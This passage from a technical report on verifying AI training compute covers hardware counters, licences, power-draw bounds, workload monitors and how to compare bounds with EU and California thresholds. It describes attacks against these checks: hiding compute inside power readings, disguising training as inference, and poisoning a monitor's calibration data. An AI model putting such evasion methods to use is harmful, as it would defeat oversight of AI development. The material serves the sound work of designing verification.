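Suppose the ten-hour gap lies between two such quotes, and the clock advanced by only six hours. The chip can't compute without power, so the upper bound for the gap falls from 3.60 × 10¹⁹ to 2.16 × 10¹⁹ operations. The verifier measures the ten hours from its own record of when it sent its challenges, so the developer can't shorten them.

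The verifier needs the reset count because the clock can lose running time. A TPM saves its clock to permanent memory only from time to time, and a sudden power cut erases whatever it hasn't saved, so a developer could hide a little running time with each cut. If the module saves at least every ten minutes and reset three times in the gap, the verifier adds half an hour to the recorded time and counts 6.5 hours, or 2.34 × 10¹⁹ operations.

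An unchanged reset count also proves that an ordinary counter, which restarts from zero at every power cycle, kept running through the gap, so the verifier can subtract the earlier reading from the later one. If the chip did restart, the new reading still covers all operations since the restart. Suppose the chip signs a report that it restarted three hours ago and has since performed 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The verifier then assumes full use only for the first seven hours of the gap, and the total comes to 2.95 × 10¹⁹ operations.

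A TPM normally sits on the server's main board, and its clock shows when the TPM had power. It can't show that a particular GPU was off, because someone could have moved the GPU to another server. The clock therefore has to be inside the AI chip. Even then, if a chip was on but idle for the whole gap, the bound would still have to include the most compute it could have done in that time.

### Licences that run out

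Counters and clocks help only when a chip comes back, but a licence limits even a chip that never does. O'Gara and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues at RAND under which a chip works at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence. Each licence allows a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or memory transfers, and a meter on the chip tracks what is left. When the allowance is gone, the chip shuts down or slows until the operator obtains a new licence.

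The licence provider signs each licence with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key in memory that the owner can't change, so the owner can't forge a licence. Each licence names the device it is for, which stops the owner from using it on several chips. Each licence also has a number that rises with every new licence, and the chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used, so old licences don't work again.

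To narrow the bound, the verifier issues a new licence only after the chip has reported its work under the old one. The chip that fails on day 10 of a 60-day run and is never seen again leaves a 50-day gap, which adds 4.3 × 10²¹ operations to the bound at a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If its last licence covered one week of work at 40% utilisation, the chip could have performed at most 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations after its last report. The licence therefore reduces the amount added for the gap by 94%, even if the chip is never found.

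Shorter licences reduce the charges but make the developer more dependent on the licence provider. Hourly licences for 100,000 chips would require about 28 new signatures a second, which is easy to do. But if the provider's servers failed, the whole run would stop within about an hour, whereas weekly licences would leave time for repairs.

The licence limits compute only if the meter counts correctly and the chip stops when the licence expires. If an expired licence only slows the chip to a tenth of its peak rate, the verifier must assume a tenth of full use for the rest of the gap. In the 50-day example, that could add up to about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, more than the licence itself allows. If the licence counts clock cycles, the verifier must assume that every cycle did as much work as possible, as with a cycle counter.

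Parts of this already exist. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock functions on Intel's chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed a minimal licensing scheme that a firmware update could add to existing AI chips within a year. The chips would have to verify their firmware, block rollbacks to older versions and have secure permanent memory, which Petrie describes as relatively common features. Hardware licensing would be more secure but would need new chips. Space on the chip isn't the obstacle, since even 10,000 of the small security blocks that Ansari reviews would take up less than 1% of an H100.

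### Boards that never report again

Handing a failed board to a custodian ends its gap, but the bound still includes the charge for the time between its last report and the handover. An inspector could sometimes remove that charge too by reading the cumulative counter from the failed board, since many faults stop a chip from training without destroying its permanent memory. The verifier can then close the gap as though the chip had reported once more.

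Suppose an inspector reads chip C's counter in the four-chip run and finds no operations after hour 6. If chip B's counter also survived its restart, the upper and lower bounds meet at 4.18 × 10¹⁹. To rely on this reading, the verifier has to trust the inspector and be sure that the board is genuine. If the memory is damaged too, the upper bound still includes the compute assumed up to the handover.

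### Working back from electricity

Evidence from outside the chip, such as readings from a meter on a power cable, has the advantage of not depending on the chip's key, its firmware or anything the chip reports.

A chip that drew no electricity performed no operations, so the verifier can count zero compute for that time. The verifier must be sure that the chip had no other power source, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

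When a chip does draw power, the verifier has to convert energy into operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a formula for this, which in units of joules is

Operations = ∫ P(t) × E(M(t)) dt

P(t) is the power draw in watts at time t, and E is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. E depends on M, a set of other measurements that includes the chip's temperature, cooling and wear. The integral gives the total number of operations over the period.

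The same paper uses measurements like these in three kinds of compute accounting, which compare a data centre's total use with the amount that verified jobs can explain.

| Option | Total use | Use that the verified jobs explain |
|---|---|---|
| A: assume efficient work | Active chip-hours | Model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × highest plausible utilisation) |
| B: estimate operations | Hardware operations, estimated high from the measurements | Model operations × lowest plausible ratio of hardware to model operations |
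| C: match signatures | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours in which the power draw or data traffic matched a verified job |

The verifier can take the declared run's compute and add the most that the unexplained chip time could have produced. Option A needs little more than an electricity meter on each server. The three-phase example run used 250,000 chip-days of H100 time at 40% utilisation. If the verifier assumes that nobody could have done the declared work at more than 60% utilisation, that work took at least 167,000 chip-days. The verifier then counts the other 83,000 at the peak rate. With all work in FP16, the total is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ from membership reports alone.

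This assumes that the developer's software is no better than the verifier thinks possible, and that a chip busy with the declared job has no room for a second one.

Option B avoids guessing the utilisation, but it relies entirely on E. It can also penalise recomputation. At the most conservative ratio of 1, a developer who repeated every forward pass would have a quarter of its hardware operations left unexplained. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests writing a maximum ratio into the rules, though banning recomputation would make training much less efficient. The paper also notes that options A and B are incompatible for training, because A assumes the most efficient use of the chips while B's strictest form assumes no recomputation.

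Option C needs a reference recording of every permitted job, made on the developer's chips or similar ones. A developer might also find a way to complete a job in fewer chip-hours without changing its signature.

### How much computation can hide in a power reading?

The number of operations per joule is hard to estimate because the developer controls most of what affects it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy used by matrix multiplication on Nvidia's A100. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold difference that came mostly from the number format. Within one format, the energy per operation still varied almost twofold with the values being multiplied, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors.

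They then asked how much hidden work could run beside a declared job without the energy total looking suspicious. A cheat runs the declared job as cheaply as possible and spends the energy saved on hidden operations. The most that this can hide, as a share of the chip's capacity in the declared format, is the smaller of two limits:

Energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔP / (r_hidden × H)

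Capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared job uses. The declared job uses between r_low and r_high of energy per operation, and the hidden work uses at least r_hidden. ΔP is the uncertainty in the chip's idle power, H is its peak rate in the declared format, and γ is the hidden format's peak rate divided by H. As h grows, the uncertainty in the declared job's power use can hide more work, but less capacity is left to do it. The hidden work is therefore greatest at the h where these two limits are equal.

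With a declared job in FP16 and hidden work in eight-bit integers, the measured costs were 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules for the declared job and 0.51 for the hidden one. Idle power was uncertain by 41 watts. The limits meet at h = 0.42, where the hidden work could equal 1.16 times everything the chip could do in FP16. (The share can exceed 1 because the A100 performs eight-bit operations twice as fast.)

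That worst case assumes a cheater can have every advantage at once, which may be impossible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran an attack. They compared an honest run with a cheating run that used the same energy. The cheating run hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's FP16 capacity. The declared job used 0.216 of that capacity, so the hidden job was almost twice as large.

Further evidence reduces the figure, but the largest reductions need strong assumptions:

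| Additional evidence or assumption | Most hidden work, as a share of FP16 capacity |
|---|---|
| Declared format confirmed | 1.16 |
| The verifier also re-runs the declared job and knows the clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work also costs at least as much as the transformer layers they measured | 0.071 |
| The chip's idle power also stays in the range of a chip in use | 0.059 |

No deployable method yet lets an outsider observe the clock speed, and without that observation the figure in the second row goes back to about 1. The figure in the third row depends on guessing what a cheat would want to compute. All the figures come from A100s in one cluster, with energy readings from the chips' own sensors. Kimpson and colleagues offer no bound for a whole facility.

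Their measurements are more useful for silent chips that were idle. These chips have no declared work, so h is zero and only the uncertainty in idle power remains. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that uncertainty of 41 watts allows 8.1 × 10¹³ operations per second, or 13% of the A100's eight-bit peak. Power readings that stay at the idle level throughout a gap could therefore remove about 87% of the full-use charge.

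Measuring power lowers the bound very little for busy chips. Suppose an A100 draws 250 watts and the verifier somehow knows that all its work was in FP16. At least 60 watts go to overhead. The other 190 could power 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 0.76 picojoules each, the lowest energy assumed for an FP16 operation. That is 80% of the FP16 peak. At 300 watts, the energy limit is above the peak rate, so it doesn't lower the bound at all.

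If the developer is honest, an estimate can be much closer to the true compute than a bound. In a 2026 experiment, an outside observer estimated the number of operations in 88 small training jobs on two linked Nvidia V100s. A formula based on power alone was more accurate than one that also used memory activity and traffic between the chips. A small neural network was more accurate still, with a median error of 10.4% on jobs it had not been trained on, but it was also the easiest method to fool. Workloads chosen to mislead it raised its median error to about 25%, and it underestimated one job by 41%. Unusually large batches of data were particularly effective at misleading it.

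A verifier would have to multiply every estimate by 1.7 to cover that worst job. Even then, the result would not be an upper bound, because a more determined attacker might find a worse one.

### Checking the kind of work

Electric current can also show what a chip was doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one H200 and recorded five-second samples. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mostly because updating the parameters causes a brief dip in power.

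They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small updates to a few added parameters into a stream of inference. A classifier not trained on this disguise detected it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the power dip raised this to at least 98%.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind couldn't remove a gap from the bound by itself. A silent chip that only ran inference may have been generating private synthetic data for the run, and that compute counts under the European Commission's guidelines. So the verifier needs to know that the chip was doing a particular permitted job.

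*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, from November 2026, tests whether supply current can reveal training hidden within permitted inference. The verifier records the current during permitted work, which in this test was idling and running one small model, and later raises an alarm whenever the current departs from the recordings. Without any examples of training to learn from, the system detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

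The verifier could relabel a gap as permitted work if this monitor raised no alarm during it. This adds the assumption that the recordings are complete and honest. In the experiment, when the recordings left out a permitted job, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while that job ran, so the verifier would notice. But if someone trained a model while the verifier was setting the alarm threshold, the monitor could fail to detect training without any sign of a problem. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 honest ones was enough to stop it from detecting one kind of hidden training.

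The remedy is to witness the recordings and later run known training jobs to check whether they set off the alarm. Those jobs have to resemble the best-hidden training, because the blinded monitor could still detect ordinary training more than 99% of the time. The experiment was small, and its attacks didn't adapt to the monitor. Its results justify further testing, but they don't yet justify removing gaps from a legally important total.

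### Network traffic and provider records

Chips training a model together must exchange data constantly, so a verifier can use the network to determine which chips could have taken part. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a cluster. The verifier would keep only the hashes, but could later ask the developer for the data behind some of them and have a secure facility check that the data match the declared work. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one false record.

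The gateway also has to stop hidden messages, so it rewrites the parts of each data packet that a sender could use as a code and changes the timing of packets. Passive optical splitters let the developer see everything that goes to the verifier, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

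This evidence can shorten the register. If the records show that a second data centre exchanged no weights or training data with the first, the verifier can leave out the second one's chips, provided nobody carried data between them on a disk. The evidence doesn't reduce the compute that the verifier must attribute to a silent chip inside the cluster because, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge, the gateway wouldn't directly prevent hidden work there, only the removal of its results.

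Network taps inside the cluster could also show whether a silent server's links carried traffic. If they carried none, the server's eight chips can't have exchanged gradients with the rest of the run. The chips could still have worked together on something that fits in one server, such as generating synthetic data, so the verifier has to count the compute they could have done toward the bound.

If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's billing records are another source of evidence. Ansari notes that providers already log chip-hours, chip types and power draw, and rates this evidence as deployable now. The records could show that a chip was rented to another customer for the whole of a gap, in which case the verifier could exclude the chip's compute during that gap from the bound. The verifier would have to trust the provider and check that the other customer wasn't working for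 the same developer. The records also cover only that provider's chips.

### What the model's progress shows

An inspector can make a separate estimate of the total from the trained model, using six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 14.2 trillion training tokens needed about 8.5 × 10²⁴ model operations, the same as the three-phase run. The inspector can count the parameters in the final weights, but the token count has to come from the training history.

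The verifier can test that history by repeating short segments of the training, as Shavit proposes. If each segment reproduces the next checkpoint from the declared data, the verifier can add up the tokens in all the segments.

A developer who wants a low count would try to leave segments out, for example by joining the histories of two different runs so that one false step replaces weeks of training. If the history has 10,000 segments and the verifier repeats 100 at random, the verifier has only a 1% chance of finding that step. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends also running tests that take little compute on every segment. The developer could also submit code that appears to train but loads ready-made weights, so the verifier has to check that the code performs training steps.

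Even a fully verified history covers only the operations needed to reach the final weights along one path. It leaves out operations used for abandoned branches, private synthetic data and recomputation. The estimate can therefore be far below the number of operations the chips performed.

Checkpoints can also show how much progress the run made during a gap. Suppose 1,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, train for an hour without recomputation, and 100 of them are silent. The steps between the checkpoints at the start and end of the hour required 1.44 × 10²¹ operations, and the meters on the 900 reporting chips account for 1.30 × 10²¹. The silent chips contributed at most the remaining 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations to those steps.

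In a fully synchronous job, this limit can fall to zero. Every chip has to finish its part of a step before any of them can start the next, so if one is missing, the whole job waits until a replacement takes over. Ten minutes with a missing member are ten minutes without progress. (Meta's fault-tolerant scheme is an exception, because the other replicas carry on.)

However, these limits cover only useful work on the declared run. The 100 silent chips could have performed 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations in the hour, which leaves 2.2 × 10²⁰ beyond their share of the training steps. During a stall, all of their time was free. They could have generated synthetic data or trained a second copy of the model to merge in later, and no checkpoint of the declared run would show it. The full-use charge has to stay unless other evidence rules out such work.

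The verifier also needs to check when the checkpoints were made. A hash proves that a checkpoint existed by the time the verifier received the hash, but the developer could have made the checkpoint days earlier and held it back. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests making the computation depend on a number that the verifier supplies. If that number determined the order of the next hour's training data, the developer couldn't have done that hour's work before receiving the number.

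### Combining the evidence

When several upper bounds apply to the same gap, the true number of operations can't exceed any of them, so the verifier should count the smallest toward the total. A bound is valid only if its assumptions hold and it covers everything the chip could have done in the gap. The limit from training progress isn't valid here because it covers only one job.

The table applies the rule to three gaps, with figures in units of 10¹⁹ operations. Each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and holds licences for at most a week of work at 40% utilisation. The third chip fails on day 10 of a 60-day run, and a custodian collects it a week later.

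| Evidence | Ten hours silent, counter survives | Ten hours silent, power for six, counter lost | Never reports again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 3.60 | 3.60 | 432 |
| Time with power | 3.60 | 2.16 | Unknown |
| Licence | 24.2 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Custody | None | None | 60.5 |
| Cumulative counter | 1.44 | None | None |
| **Smallest bound** | 1.44 | 2.16 | 24.2 |

The total charge falls from 439 to 27.8, a reduction of 94%. Nearly all of it comes from the licence on the lost chip.

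Some evidence, such as a power meter reading for a whole server, covers a group of chips. The verifier adds up the smallest bound for each chip in the group, compares the sum with the bound from the group evidence, and uses the lower of the two as the group's bound.

Averaging a bound with an estimate would be a mistake. For a ten-hour gap, the midpoint between the full-use charge of 3.60 and an estimate of 1.44 is 2.52. The midpoint isn't a bound, because a chip that worked at 80% of its peak would have performed 2.88. It isn't a best guess either, because the full-use charge isn't a prediction of what the chip did. The verifier can report the estimate separately from the bound.

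Evidence that is only probably right needs similar care. Suppose the verifier lowers the charges on 1,000 gaps, and each lower charge has an independent 1% chance of being too low. Then at least one is almost certainly too low. To keep the chance of any error below 1%, the verifier would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 per gap. The classifiers and monitors tested so far have much higher error rates.

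Always choosing the smallest bound makes the total depend on whichever source gave the lowest figure for each gap, and a tampered source is likely to give the lowest. A more cautious verifier could use the second-smallest bound, which holds even if any one source for that gap is wrong. In the table this gives 3.60, 3.60 and 60.5, for a total of 67.7. That is more than twice the total from the smallest bounds but still 85% below the full-use charge. This protects the verifier only if the sources can fail separately. A counter and a licence that use the same meter would both be wrong if someone broke the meter.

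Sources can also contradict each other. If the verified training history shows that a model needed 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations but the upper bound from the chips is 4.3 × 10²⁴, then the meters are wrong, the register is incomplete or part of the history is false. Meters that count each fused multiply-add as one operation instead of two would produce this twofold difference. Until the verifier finds the cause, it can't rely on the lower figure.

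## Comparing the bound with a threshold

Once a verifier has narrowed the bounds as far as the evidence allows, it still has to decide whether the run exceeded a legal limit. The EU and California thresholds both apply to totals above a stated figure, so a total exactly at the figure is still allowed. The comparison has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition | What follows, if the assumptions hold |
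|---|---|---|
| Cleared | The upper bound is at or below the threshold | The run did not exceed it |
| Exceeded | The lower bound is above the threshold | The run exceeded it |
| Undecided | The threshold lies between the bounds | The evidence fits both answers |

The second outcome needs an extra step if the law excludes some of the chips' operations, which then have to be subtracted from the lower bound. For example, a metered lower bound includes recomputed activations, which the European Commission excludes. With one full recomputation, only three-quarters of the metered operations count, so a lower bound of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would shrink to 9 × 10²⁴ and the run would be undecided under the EU threshold. The upper bound doesn't need this step.

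Engineers who inspect manufactured parts have the same problem when a measurement falls close to a tolerance limit. In one standard, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1998) notes that nobody can then prove whether the part conforms, and advises the supplier and customer to agree beforehand on what to do. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022) also recognises inconclusive results but doesn't prescribe what should happen next. A compute agreement would have to specify this.

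### The gap budget

A developer will want to know how much chip-time can go unattested before the verifier can no longer clear the run. With metered reports, the upper bound is HT × [(1 − g)u + g], where H is the peak rate, T the registered chip-time, g the unattested share and u the average utilisation in attested time. Let θ be the threshold divided by HT. The verifier can clear the run if

(1 − g)u + g ≤ θ

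Solving for g gives the largest unattested share that still clears the run:

g* = (θ − u) / (1 − u)

If u is greater than θ, there is no budget. If θ is 1 or more, the chips couldn't have reached the threshold even at full use, and any number of gaps is acceptable.

Suppose 20,000 chips with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s train for 90 days at 40% utilisation. At full use they would perform 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations, so at 40% they perform 6.2 × 10²⁵. Against a threshold of 10²⁶, θ is 0.643 and

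g* = (0.643 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.405

The verifier can therefore clear the run with up to about 40% of its chip-time (729,000 of its 1.8 million chip-days) unattested. Even if a developer stopped chips from attesting for all of that time and ran them at their peak rate throughout, the true total would be 10²⁶, which is still within the limit.

Even with no gaps, membership reports give a bound of the full 1.56 × 10²⁶, so they can't be used to show that the same run stayed below the threshold. They could be only if the run ended within 57 days or used no more than 12,860 chips throughout the 90 days.

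The budget of 40% is generous if only failed servers go silent, which left just 0.4% of the chip-time unattested in the Llama 3 scenario. But at the same failure rate, 20,000 chips would have about 10.5 interruptions a day. If each one silenced every chip for an hour, the share would be 44%, which is over the budget. The budget also changes a good deal with the details of the run:

| Change to the example | Largest unattested share |
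|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Chips average 20% utilisation | 55% |
| Chips average 60% utilisation | 11% |
| Silent chips could have used a format twice as fast | 15% |
| Silent chips could have used a format 8.75 times as fast, as on Rubin | 2.9% |
| The developer reserves 5 × 10²⁴ operations for later fine-tuning | 35% |

In the Rubin case, even ten minutes of shared silence per interruption would be too much, since it leaves 7.3% of the chip-time unattested.

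### What a verifier can do with an undecided run

If half of the example run's chip-time is unattested, the upper bound is 1.09 × 10²⁶ and the lower bound is 3.1 × 10²⁵. The threshold lies between them, so the bounds don't show whether the run exceeded it. The threshold is near the upper bound, but this doesn't make a violation improbable, because the bounds don't assign probabilities to the values between them.

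The verifier can calculate how much evidence is missing. The run is 171,000 chip-days over its gap budget. The developer could bring the run within budget with meter readings that show normal work for 171,000 of its 900,000 silent chip-days, or with proof that chips were switched off for 103,000 of them.

It is also worth calculating how hard the silent chips would have had to work to reach the threshold. As a share of their peak rate, this is

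v* = [θ − (1 − g)u] / g

which comes to 89% here. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives about 90% as the top of the range that chips achieve in practice, so a violation would have required nearly perfect use of every silent chip for weeks. If the verifier had only membership reports, all 20,000 chips would have had to average 64%. For a run on 30,000 chips the figure would be 43%, which is quite normal for training. A low v* doesn't show that the developer cheated, but it is a good reason to investigate sooner.

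The verifier can then work through the same paper's list of responses to ambiguous findings. One is to request clarification, and arms-control studies have found a permanent commission of experts useful for this. In a compute case, the verifier would ask for stored meter readings and custody records. It could then run a focused investigation, in which inspectors read the counters on the boards with the longest gaps and check that part of the cluster more often. Developers have a reason to keep good records because these investigations are disruptive.

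After that, the methods become more intrusive. The developer's own employees might examine the declared work on the verifier's behalf, and eventually the verifier's staff might read the training code themselves, which would compromise confidentiality. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that clusters shut down during the investigation. A verified shutdown stops the upper bound from growing but doesn't lower it, so it doesn't help once the run is over.

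*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, argues that a verification system deters less if a cheater can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, but that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every technical fault as a violation. The draft calls for tests to learn which false alarms are typical, and for an agreed series of disclosures that always ends in a finding of either error or malice.

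That last demand may be impossible to meet for gaps. If a fire destroys a rack of chips and their counters, disclosure can't recover the readings. Some runs will stay undecided even with full cooperation, so the rules need a default answer for them.

### Who should carry the burden of proof?

The case for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer controls the evidence, while the verifier can only ask for it. Scher and Thiergart take this approach in their version of compute accounting, which requires a data centre's operator to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

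EU practice seems to be only a partial precedent. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider whose model meets the compute threshold bears the burden of showing that the model doesn't have high-impact capabilities. This assumes both sides have already accepted the compute figure, and the guidelines don't settle who has to prove it.

The main argument for putting the burden on the verifier is that it avoids false alarms against honest developers. How common these would be depends on the type of report. With membership reports alone and 40% utilisation, a developer can't clear any run that uses more than 40% of the threshold. With meters, if readings are lost for 1% of the chip-time while the chips work normally, it can clear any run up to 98.5% of the threshold. Until trustworthy meters exist, a rule that presumes guilt would flag many compliant runs, and their developers could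 do little about it.

The burden of proof should probably depend on the consequences for the developer. If an undecided result only means that the developer must notify the regulator and assess its model's risks, then the developer should have to show that it stayed below the threshold, because a mistake only leads to unnecessary paperwork and testing. Before imposing a fine or sanctions, the verifier should have to show that the lower bound exceeds the threshold, or that the developer falsified or withheld evidence. The bound should still include gaps that the verifier caused, but they shouldn't count against the developer in either case.

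A treaty against a catastrophic risk might reasonably put the burden of proof on the developer throughout. The parties would then accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed violations. They ought to require meters first.

The EU's procedure gives a developer with an undecided run some reason to come forward. The developer can notify the Commission and argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission then considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, along with evidence of the model's capabilities, and the developer has a right to be heard before the Commission rejects its argument. If the developer stays silent and the run turns out to have exceeded the threshold, the Commission can designate the model anyway and may fine the developer. The duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, even if the Commission decides later.

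### What the 30% margin is for

The Commission's 30% margin describes the likely error in a provider's best guess. Applying that margin to a worst-case bound, or confusing the bound with the best guess, can lead to several kinds of mistakes.

If half of the chip-time in the example run is unattested, the evidence is consistent with a total of up to 1.09 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold of 10²⁶. A verifier might instead add 30% to the developer's estimate of 6.2 × 10²⁵ and treat the result, 8.1 × 10²⁵, as an upper bound. That would clear the run on the developer's word.

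It might instead subtract 30% from the upper bound before comparing it with the threshold, so any bound up to 1.43 × 10²⁶ would pass. The gap budget would rise from 40% to 86%. A developer could then leave 86% of its chip-time unattested, run the chips at their peak rate during that time, and exceed the threshold by 43% without failing the test.

A provider could also make the opposite mistake and report the worst-case bound as its estimate. For Reflection's Beam run, the bound from membership reports would fall far outside the 30% margin, and reporting it would bring duties that don't apply to a run of that size. The provider should report its best estimate, and the verifier should keep the bound as a separate figure.

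The guidelines compare the estimate with the threshold without adding the margin. A provider that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission, although a true total of 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still be within the 30% margin.

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers estimate compute from both the hardware and the model's size, then report the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower figure. They note that the two estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. If the estimates were 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁴, the harmonic mean would be 8 × 10²⁴, which is under the EU threshold even though one estimate is over it. The harmonic mean therefore can't serve as a bound, though it may be a sensible way to combine two honest estimates. The researchers also suggest treating a discrepancy of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance, but a verifier would need a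 much stricter test for a run near the threshold.

### Watching the bound during a run

The Commission expects providers to estimate their total compute before the main training run, since they have to allocate chips in advance. If the estimate meets the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, they should monitor actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, including later fine-tuning.

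Erben and colleagues propose that developers give notice when they commit the chips, usually between a few days and two weeks before training starts. They list what a developer should know by then, including its cluster specifications, expected utilisation, number format, estimated hardware failure rates, and shortest and longest planned duration. This information is enough to forecast the gap budget when combined with an estimate of how long chips go without attesting after a failure.

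Once training is under way, the remaining budget, in chip-time, is

[threshold − upper bound so far − (u × H × remaining chip-time)] / [H × (1 − u)]

The numerator is the room left under the threshold if the rest of the run goes to plan and no more reports go missing. The denominator is how much more each second of silence adds than a second of reported work. The table applies the formula to the example run on day 45, when 900,000 chip-days remain.

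| Gaps so far | Upper bound so far (10²⁵) | Gap budget left (chip-days) | Share of remaining chip-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 639,000 | 71% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 459,000 | 51% |
| 60% | 5.9 | 189,000 | 21% |

In the last row, the upper bound is still far below the threshold of 10²⁶, but if gaps continue at 60%, the bound will cross it 76 days into the run. A verifier that waits until then loses a month in which it could have recovered readings or fixed a broken link. It should open an inquiry as soon as the recent share of gaps is higher than the share that the remaining budget allows. On day 45, this rule would flag the last row but not the other two.

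Missing reports shouldn't trigger the inquiry before they are due. With daily reports, counting the 20,000 chips at full use adds 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations to the bound between batches, and most of that is subtracted when the next batch arrives. The verifier should therefore test the bound as it stood at the last reporting deadline.

Late reports restore some of the budget if they contain meter readings that cover the gaps. Suppose a network fault caused most of the 60% of gaps, and stored readings later account for 300,000 chip-days at 40% utilisation. The upper bound falls from 5.9 × 10²⁵ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, the lower bound rises from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 2.3 × 10²⁵, and the remaining budget grows to 489,000 chip-days. A valid late reading can change a run's status from undecided to cleared or exceeded. It can't overturn a clearance, but discovering a copied key or a broken meter can.

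Extending the run can also use up the gap budget. If the developer extends the example run from 90 to 120 days, the planned total rises to 8.3 × 10²⁵, and the budget for the whole run falls from 729,000 chip-days to 329,000. The developer should base its forecast on the longest duration it is considering.

### A checklist for a submitted bound

Erben and colleagues want providers to keep records of the cluster, utilisation, duration, model architecture and estimation method. An inspector could use these records to check an estimate. Checking a bound also requires a full account of the chips and the periods when each one did not attest.

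| Part of the submission | What to check |
|---|---|
| Register | It lists every chip the developer controlled, including spares and chips used for synthetic data or fine-tuning, or proves that the missing ones couldn't have contributed. Each entry gives the chip's model and dates. |
| Peak rate | It is the highest rate in any format the chip could have used, at the highest clock speed its owner could set. Any lower rate has evidence behind it. |
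| Gap list | Every gap has a chip, a start and an end. Gaps and attested intervals together add up to the registered chip-time. |
| Charges | Each gap counts at full use unless the submission names evidence for less. An average or percentile makes the total an estimate. |
| Narrowing evidence | The submission states which gaps each source covers, whether any sources depend on the same meter or key, and what the bound would be without each one. |
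| Assumptions | They appear in full, with the effect on the bound if each one is false. |
| Both bounds | They count the same kind of operations as the threshold, or the submission explains the adjustment. The difference between them equals the sum of the charges. The developer's best estimate appears separately. |
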